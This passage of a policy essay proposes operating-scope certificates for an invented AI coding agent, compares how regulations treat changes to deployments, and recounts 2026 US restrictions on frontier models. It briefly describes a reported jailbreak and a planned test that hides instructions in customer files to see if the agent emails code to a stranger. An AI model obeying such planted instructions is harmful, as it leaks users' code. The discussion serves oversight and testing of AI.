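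With this approach, a customer has no permission until there is evidence, so nobody has to argue over whether a change is material. But shoppers are exposed to the agent during the live trial, before the evidence is complete, and evidence from the replica applies only as far as the replica resembles the shop. Rare disasters won't show up in 3,000 installations. Someone must also be able to block pairs that are not yet permitted, or the certificate will merely record what customers are already doing.

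A car's contexts are also easier to list than a coding agent's. A car's sensors can detect that it is on a freeway in fog, but a coding agent can't see that a nurse will rely on a database change. The method therefore works better for the tool and autonomy limits than for the limit on uses.

### The whole scope in one statement

Shortened and put together, the six limits for the invented agent fit on a page that the developer could attach to each contract:

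- *Uses*: web applications and their databases, in software the customer runs for its own business. Database work is at most a tenth of tasks. No patient records, no scoring of people, no physical machinery.
- *Users*: adult employees and contractors with personal accounts. A named programmer accepts every change. Requests to break into computers stay blocked, except for a vetted team.
- *Tools*: listed tools only, in a copy of the code with no outside connection, passwords or live data.
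- *Autonomy*: up to 40 minutes or 120 actions between human checks, with a security-key approval for each action on a short list.
- *Fine-tuning*: only through the developer's service, and only after the new version has passed its tests. The weights stay with the developer.
- *Scaffold and compute*: the developer's scaffold, at most 5 million tokens for each attempt at a task, and at most three attempts.
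- *Changes*: the developer may edit the standing instructions under an agreed plan, with a full test after every tenth edit. Any change that goes beyond the other six conditions waits for a review. The whole certificate comes up for review after a year, or sooner after a serious incident.

The last condition combines a change plan, a count of small steps and a calendar. The other six are thresholds, most of them set at an observable level.

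### Five changes to the invented agent

Suppose five things happen between March and July. The retailer fine-tunes the agent on 2,000 of its own checked changes. The bank replaces the developer's scaffold with its own loop, and another customer writes a script that approves every change automatically. The developer then adds an email tool that any customer can switch on, and opens sign-up to anyone with an email address.

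The table assumes that the developer's network is large enough to be covered by all these rules and that the developer has adopted the two companies' rules. The entries are judgements about how each rule would probably apply, because no decisions on cases like these have been published under any of them.

| Change | EU Code: full assessment | State laws: new report | OpenAI's 2025 list | Google DeepMind's 2025 rule | The agent's own scope |
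|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small fine-tune | Unlikely | No, unless the developer's definition covers it | No, as it covers offering fine-tuning, not each job | Only if performance rises materially | Tests on the new version |
| Bank's own scaffold | Unlikely for one customer | No | No | No | Review |
| Automatic approval | Unlikely for one customer | No | No | No | Review |
| Email tool for everyone | Possibly, before release | No | If it counts as a significant feature | Only if it counts as a new capability | Review |
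| Open sign-up | Probably, before release | No | Probably | No | Review |

None of these changes would trigger the EU's one-third compute rule, because the fine-tuning job uses far too little compute and the others involve no training.

Apart from the agent's own scope, no rule clearly covers automatic approval, even though it removes the person who was catching most of the faults. This is partly because only one customer made the change and partly because the rules focus on catastrophic abilities. A script that presses "accept" adds no such abilities and leaves the network and its tools unchanged. If a thousand customers did the same and the developer found out, it would have a stronger case for calling this a material change in use under the EU Code.

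Under the agent's own scope, each of these changes triggers a review, but the reviews differ, which costs less than repeating the same one every time. The fine-tuned version only has to pass the 1,000 questions and 5,000 coding tasks set by the fine-tuning limit. For the bank's loop, the reviewer runs it as the bank does and has a programmer check the output. The email tool breaks the ban on outside connections, so the reviewer would hide instructions in the customer's files and see whether they trick the agent into emailing code to a stranger. Open sign-up needs a trial with people who can't program. It also needs a harder test of the filters, because the developer will no longer know who is using the agent.

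Automatic approval needs the largest review because the January results all assumed that a programmer had checked each change. The reviewer would have to measure how many faults reach the finished software without that check. At the rate assumed earlier, this would be 20 per 1,000 changes instead of 2, and the reviewer might well refuse to recertify the system.

### Testing combinations

Reviewing the five changes separately would not show what happens when one customer makes several at once. The number of possible combinations grows quickly. Suppose each of the six dimensions has only three levels, as in this invented scale, where access widens from left to right.

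| Dimension | Least access | Middle | Most access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses | Web pages | Web pages and databases | Any software |
| Users | Anyone, with hacking filters on | Programmers, with filters partly relaxed | Vetted security testers, with filters off |
| Tools | Reads code only | Edits and tests a copy | Works on live servers |
| Autonomy | A person approves each action | 40-minute runs | Overnight runs |
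| Fine-tuning | None | On data the developer has scanned | On any data |
| Scaffold and compute | 5 million tokens | 50 million tokens | The customer's own loop |

Six dimensions with three levels each give 3⁶ = 729 configurations. Running 5,000 tasks in each at $1 a task would cost about $3.6 million, and the reviewer would have to repeat the tests for the next network.

There is a shortcut if risk always rises with access. Write R(x) for the risk of a configuration x, and suppose that

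R(x) ≤ R(y) whenever y gives at least as much access as x in every dimension.

If more access never lowers risk, the configuration with the most access in all six dimensions is the riskiest of the 729. The reviewer can test that one for $5,000, and if its risk is acceptable, so is the risk of the other 728. Worst-case tests in company frameworks use the same reasoning. If a model without filters and with a strong scaffold can't help build a weapon, the version on sale can't either.

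If the agent fails at full access, which is likely with live servers and overnight runs, the reviewer learns nothing from the shortcut about the other configurations. The reviewer then has to look for the boundary between safe and unsafe configurations. That could mean testing up to 141 of them, the size of the largest set in which no configuration gives at least as much access as another in every dimension. Software testers often test only enough configurations to include every pair of levels from different dimensions at least once, which takes about a dozen here. But this can miss a danger that needs three conditions at once.

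The other weakness is that risk doesn't always rise with access. In the table, vetted security testers have the most access, because AI companies unlock abilities as users prove their expertise. The risk of deliberate misuse rises with access, but the risk of ordinary mistakes falls. In the invented figures used earlier, programmers let through 2 serious faults per 1,000 changes, while office managers who can't read code let through 18. A reviewer who tested only the configuration with the most access would recruit experts, measure 2 per 1,000, and miss a rate nine times higher among the users with the least access.

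The medical trial described earlier showed this kind of gap. Members of the public using language models did far worse than the same models working alone. Testing only the model would have been a bad guide to results with a person in charge, even though that arrangement sounds safer.

Narrowing the operating scope along other dimensions can also increase risk. An agent that can only read code hands over changes it has never run, so it may do more damage than one that can test them in a copy of the code. A programmer who has to approve every action may check each one less carefully.

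The reviewer therefore has to decide, for each dimension, whether a tighter limit could make things worse. Suppose it concludes that this is possible for users and autonomy but not for the other four. It can then set those four to the most access the proposed scope allows and test every combination of the remaining two, which makes 3 × 3 = 9 configurations and costs $45,000. A narrower scope requires fewer tests. If the developer's software blocks overnight runs for everyone, only six of the nine configurations need testing.

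The reviewer could be wrong about the four. To check, it could test 20 configurations picked at random from those of the 729 that the scope permits, and see whether any does worse than the nine tests predicted. If one in ten permitted configurations does worse, a sample of 20 has about an 88 per cent chance of including at least one (1 − 0.9²⁰). At $5,000 each, the 20 tests would cost $100,000, more than twice as much as the original nine.

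## Enforcing the scope: who can refuse, suspend or withdraw

A reviewer can decide that the bank's overnight loop needs a new review but can't switch the loop off. Switching it off requires control of the machines, a contract or legal authority, and in the invented case no single organisation has all three.

| Who | Source of power | What they can do | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Runs the model and writes the contract | Refuse a request, remove a tool, suspend an account, withdraw the model | Sees little of what happens on customers' servers |
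| Cloud host | Runs the machines through which some customers reach the model | Cut off a customer, stop offering the model | Has no reason to read the scope unless a contract requires it |
| Deployer | Owns the accounts and servers | Revoke passwords, remove the agent | Often wants the expansion |
| Auditor | Appointment by the developer, sometimes because a law requires it | Refuse to sign a report | Can't stop anyone |
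| Regulator | Statute | Order changes, impose fines, restrict sales | Usually learns last |

The developer can act fastest. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes how this works for hacking and biology. Filters check the answer while the model is writing it. If a filter finds a likely violation, the software can pause the answer while a larger model checks the conversation, and withhold the answer if the larger model classifies it as forbidden. A flag can also lead to a review of the whole account, which helps distinguish an attacker from a security researcher who uses the same terms.

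Such filters suit requests that are dangerous in themselves. The bank's loop would pass all of them because its requests are for ordinary banking software, so the developer would have to act on the missing task key or on the contract.

Auditors' findings can depend on who chooses and pays them. In Gujarat, India, factories used to choose and pay the firms that measured their pollution, and the firms often reported readings just under the legal limit when the true ones were above it. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which some factories were instead randomly assigned auditors, who were paid from a central pool and subject to spot checks. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories they audited then cut their pollution. An AI developer that picks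 its own auditor creates the same conflict of interest as the factories that picked theirs.

### The American restrictions of June 2026

The United States hurriedly tried out government gating of AI models in the summer of 2026. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of hacking ability. Developers may ask whether a model qualifies, then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom they choose together with officials. These steps are voluntary, and the order cannot be used as authority for mandatory licensing.

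Ten days later the government issued a mandatory export control directive that barred every foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, whether inside or outside the country. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Balchand (2026), in *US Government Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5*, says this lasted 18 days, and De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, says 19. They probably differ because the government lifted the controls on 30 June and Anthropic restored access on 1 July.

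The cause was a reported jailbreak. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) identifies Amazon as the company that reported it. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. According to the statement, this turned up a few minor, already known weaknesses, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do the same. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* adds that in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a weakness. The government has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't determine how serious the jailbreak was. But reading a codebase and fixing its flaws is also the invented coding agent's ordinary work.

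In late June the White House next asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first such request to an American company before a launch. OpenAI wrote that it had started with a small group of partners and disclosed their participation to the government. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports stricter terms, which OpenAI hadn't expected, with about 20 partners and government approval of each customer.

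| Date | Step | What the government limited |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 suspended | Users, by nationality |
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 released in preview | Users, by a list of partners |
| From 28 June | Mythos 5 partly restored | Users, to about 100 US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure |
| 1 July | Fable 5 restored worldwide | Nothing about use, but Anthropic took on duties |

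The figure of 100 comes from Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). According to the Commerce Secretary's letter, quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on standards for future releases, and report malicious activity. Anthropic also trained a new filter, which according to Tom's Hardware blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, reviewed the safeguards. Access through Amazon, Google and Microsoft's clouds was due to return after Anthropic's own services, so a customer's restart date depended partly on where it had bought the model.

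### Did any of this turn on scope?

Hardly any of this concerned operating scope. The NSA's test measures what a model can do. The June restrictions all applied to users, and none covered tools, unsupervised running time, fine-tuning or the kind of work. The partial return of Mythos 5 came closest to an indication, because it went to organisations with a particular job, though nobody published the criteria for choosing them.

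No customer had expanded its use of Fable, either. The network stayed much the same between its release and the order, while officials learned something about its filters. That is a legitimate reason for a new review, and the EU's Code of Practice recognizes it when the original tests turn out to be unreliable. But if a retailer had connected Fable to its live servers that same week, nothing in the order would have alerted the government.

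The suspension tested how well a limit works when nobody can observe its boundary. When California barred Waymo from freeways, the cars kept driving on city streets because the software could tell the two apart. Anthropic couldn't tell foreign nationals from Americans, so a limit meant for foreign nationals cut off all users. The law firm Greenberg Traurig concluded in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that developers and their customers need to consider controls for checking users' nationality.

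### Arguments over the government's role

Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, and Ball, a former White House adviser who opposes licensing, both called the new arrangement de facto licensing within days of each other. In *What Should Be Done*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, Ball objects that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements for a licence. He expected every request for general release to be refused until a standard existed. Developers recover much of a model's training cost in its first few months on sale, so each week of delay is expensive. He also thinks that developers can only learn to set filters well from large-scale public use.

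His prediction was too gloomy. Fable was back worldwide by 1 July and the restrictions on GPT-5.6 lasted about two weeks, both ending before the government had finished its framework. The complaint about unknown requirements has held up better. The White House completed the framework in August but still hadn't released it on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

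Some of the critics accept the case for review. Ball calls the security concerns serious, and De Mooy thinks review before release is reasonable in principle because governments have long done it for technologies with both civilian and military uses. Anthropic itself wants officials to be able to block unsafe releases, under a law with a fair and transparent process. It objects that no developer can make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so a rule that one narrow jailbreak justifies a recall would stop nearly every new release. Anthropic has an obvious interest in making this argument, but I find it hard to answer. A published threshold for how severe a jailbreak must be to justify a recall would solve the problem.

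De Mooy proposes such thresholds. Export rules for encryption used to state the key length that triggered controls, while the government kept its code-breaking methods secret. She thinks officials could likewise publish the kinds of capability that trigger a review. She would also add checks for material changes after training and for how widely a model is deployed, which would bring the process closer to a review of scope. Each review would end in one of a few stated outcomes, with written reasons and a right of appeal. If the review missed its deadline, the developer could release the model.

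That last proposal is the most debatable. Under American drug law, a company may start a human trial 30 days after applying unless the FDA orders a hold, but it can't sell the drug until the FDA approves it. Release by default is reasonable where the first users are few and closely watched, as in a trial. For a general release, a slow or understaffed agency could let a dangerous model out by missing a deadline. Ball notes that CAISI's staff were reportedly under a stop-work order for much of the crisis.

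Voluntary review has different weaknesses. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that a major developer could decline to take part, or that officials could define covered models too narrowly. The critics don't regard the scheme as voluntary because the June directive suggests that refusing might be unwise.

### What followed, to December 2026

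On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page set of voluntary commitments that contains no penalty. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) and later statements describe four layers: controls on models in training and in use, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and a committee of the board.

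CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists some deadlines that became public on 3 December. The companies are to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, and have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. The deadline for hiring the auditors is therefore a month before the deadline for the standards they will audit against. Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026) reports that the signatories will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and that standards for the audits themselves still need developing.

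The accord's controls are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways". An auditor can check that only against a statement of which ways are expected. An operating scope would supply that statement, but the accord doesn't ask for one. The commitments also cover only what the model does, so a customer who removes the human check doesn't breach them. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *What's In A Name* (2026), observes that voluntary commitments can over time shape what people consider reasonable conduct, even for companies that didn't sign. A court might then hold a careless developer to them.

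Binding federal rules seem unlikely soon. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, which is openly partisan in favour of regulation, Wiblin counts at least 250 Democrats in the new House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a presidential veto takes 290 and 67 votes, so 40 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans would have to join them. He thinks incident reporting and whistleblower protection might get that many votes, but doubts that a strong general law would. A Justice Department task force, announced in November, will write guidance on prosecuting unlawful uses of AI and on judging companies' compliance measures (Bracewell, *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, 2026). Prosecutors can charge intruders who ignore any operating scope, but only after the offence.

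### European and state powers

The European Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents. If those aren't enough, or if it is investigating systemic risk, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and it can require access through an API or to the source code. It can then ask the developer to comply with the law, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

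The Commission doesn't appear to have fined a developer or restricted a model under these powers by early December, so nobody knows how quickly it would act. The procedure gives companies reasons they can contest and a chance to reply, and it will surely be slower than a letter that takes effect on arrival.

These powers apply to the company that provides the model. For high-risk systems, the AI Act also binds the deployer, who must follow the provider's instructions for use and suspend a system that seems to present a risk. These duties resemble an aircraft's operating limitations and are the most direct legal support for a written scope in AI law. They don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, and they wouldn't cover the invented bank, since software doesn't count as high-risk just because a bank wrote it.

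In the American states, fines are the main sanction. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation under SB 53, and New York's law will allow $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. California's heaviest duties apply to developers with revenue above $500 million, so the maximum fine for one violation is less than 0.2 per cent of their annual revenue. Illinois will also require a yearly independent audit from 2028. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from a think tank that generally prefers light regulation, describes transparency as the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules could.

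A developer can break these laws by ignoring its own published framework. If the framework included an operating scope, the state could enforce that scope against the developer, but still not against the retailer.

### When buyers read too much into a certificate

A certificate for web programming may reassure a hospital that wants to use the AI for something else. The best evidence of this kind of mistake comes from drugs. *U.S. Physician Knowledge of the FDA-Approved Indications and Evidence Base for Commonly Prescribed Drugs* (Chen, Wynia and colleagues, 2009) reports a survey of about 1,200 American doctors, the people drug labels are written for. It asked them whether the FDA had approved particular drugs for particular uses. The average doctor was right 55 per cent of the time, and 41 per cent believed that the FDA had approved at least one use for which the evidence was uncertain or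 absent.

Patients read even more into approval. In a survey of nearly 3,000 American adults that Schwartz and Woloshin published in 2011, 39 per cent thought the FDA approved only "extremely effective" drugs, and a quarter thought it approved only drugs without serious side effects.

Nobody seems to have measured how buyers read a certificate for an AI system, but loose language is already in use. The Commerce Secretary announced that his department had worked to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, when a restriction had simply ended after a review of the filters. De Mooy expects companies to be able to advertise that a model completed the government's 30 days.

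Plain wording helps somewhat. Schwartz and Woloshin also ran a randomised trial that gave some people a short explanation of what approval does and doesn't mean. When choosing between two cholesterol drugs, 71 per cent of them picked the one shown to prevent heart attacks, compared with 59 per cent of people without the explanation. Even with the explanation, 29 per cent did not pick that drug, so a scope that relies on buyers reading it should also have a technical limit wherever possible.

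### When refused users go elsewhere

If the developer blocks the bank's loop, the bank might switch to a rival developer whose agent has no operating scope and run the loop there, with no developer checking the work.

Some users do move from services that comply with a restriction to services that don't. Several American states require adult websites to check visitors' ages, and some sites ignore the law. *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang and colleagues, 2025) estimates that these laws reduced searches for the largest compliant site by 51 per cent and increased searches for its main non-compliant rival by 48 per cent. The percentages have different bases, so they don't show that nearly everyone moved, and searches aren't visits. Displacement can also do more harm than the original use. Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018) found that after the maker of the painkiller OxyContin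 made the pills harder to crush in 2010, heroin deaths rose more in states where more people had been misusing OxyContin.

There is little evidence on this for AI. Anthropic's claim that GPT-5.5 could find the same weaknesses implies that anyone cut off in June could have switched to that model, but there seem to be no published figures on where Fable's users went. Users could also switch to open models, with the lag already described.

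Delay and inconvenience still stop some people, which is probably worth a lot for dangerous abilities. But they are unlikely to stop the bank, which has money and a lawful purpose, so the developer does better to offer customers like it a quick route to a wider permission. Most banks would wait three weeks for eight-hour runs to be tested, but not a year. Rules that apply to every developer would also remove much of the reason to switch to a rival, as long as they can be enforced against that rival.

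### When the scope leaves nothing out

A developer can also avoid scope expansions by defining the scope so broadly that nothing falls outside it. After a fatal crash in Florida in 2019, American investigators found that a Tesla driver had been using Autopilot on a road with cross traffic, where Tesla had not designed it to operate. Tesla had argued that an operational design domain didn't apply to driver assistance, because the driver decides where to use it. A coding-agent developer could similarly define its agent's scope as "any software the customer considers suitable".

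This is one case, and too few AI scopes exist for anyone to have counted how many are too wide. Developers can also have an incentive to claim too little, as the medical developers Cato describes did when they understated what their products could do. Developers will tend to write a narrow scope when the claim costs money, and a wide one when leaving the scope does.

The remedy is to require more evidence for a wider scope. Suppose the reviewer wants 3,000 tasks without a serious failure for each kind of software, the same standard as for the retailer's installations. At $1 a task, testing would cost $6,000 for a scope covering web pages and databases, and $120,000 for one covering 40 kinds of software. A developer that wants "any software" would have to list the kinds, and the reviewer could exclude those without evidence. Large developers could still afford a wide scope, but they would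 have to run the tests to get it.

### An enforcement clause for the coding agent

For the invented agent, the clause might read:

- The developer's software refuses whatever it can recognise as out of scope, such as an unlisted tool or a run past 40 minutes.
- If a person has to judge, the developer first turns off the feature in question. The customer has five working days to explain, and the rest of the account keeps working.
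- The developer may suspend a whole account at once only if the agent is attacking someone, has leaked passwords, or could injure a person.
- A customer can appeal to the reviewer, who answers in writing within ten working days.
- The reviewer can withdraw the certificate without the developer's consent. The developer then tells every customer within a day, and cloud hosts apply the withdrawal within two.
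- Customers pay for reviews through a common fund, and the fund's managers choose the reviewer.
- The first page of the certificate lists the excluded uses and the number of tests behind each permitted one. Nobody may advertise the agent as approved without naming what it is approved for.

The five-day delay is a compromise, since a bad expansion can do damage within hours. It is tolerable here because most of the dangerous changes fall under the first or third condition.

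Code the agent has already written keeps running after the developer suspends the account. Suppose the developer finds out in September that the hospital group has been using the agent on its medication records since June, and that the hospital's programmers have accepted 300 changes. The developer then has to give the hospital a list of those changes from its logs. A programmer needs about 100 hours to check them at 20 minutes each, starting with any that decide which medicines a nurse sees.
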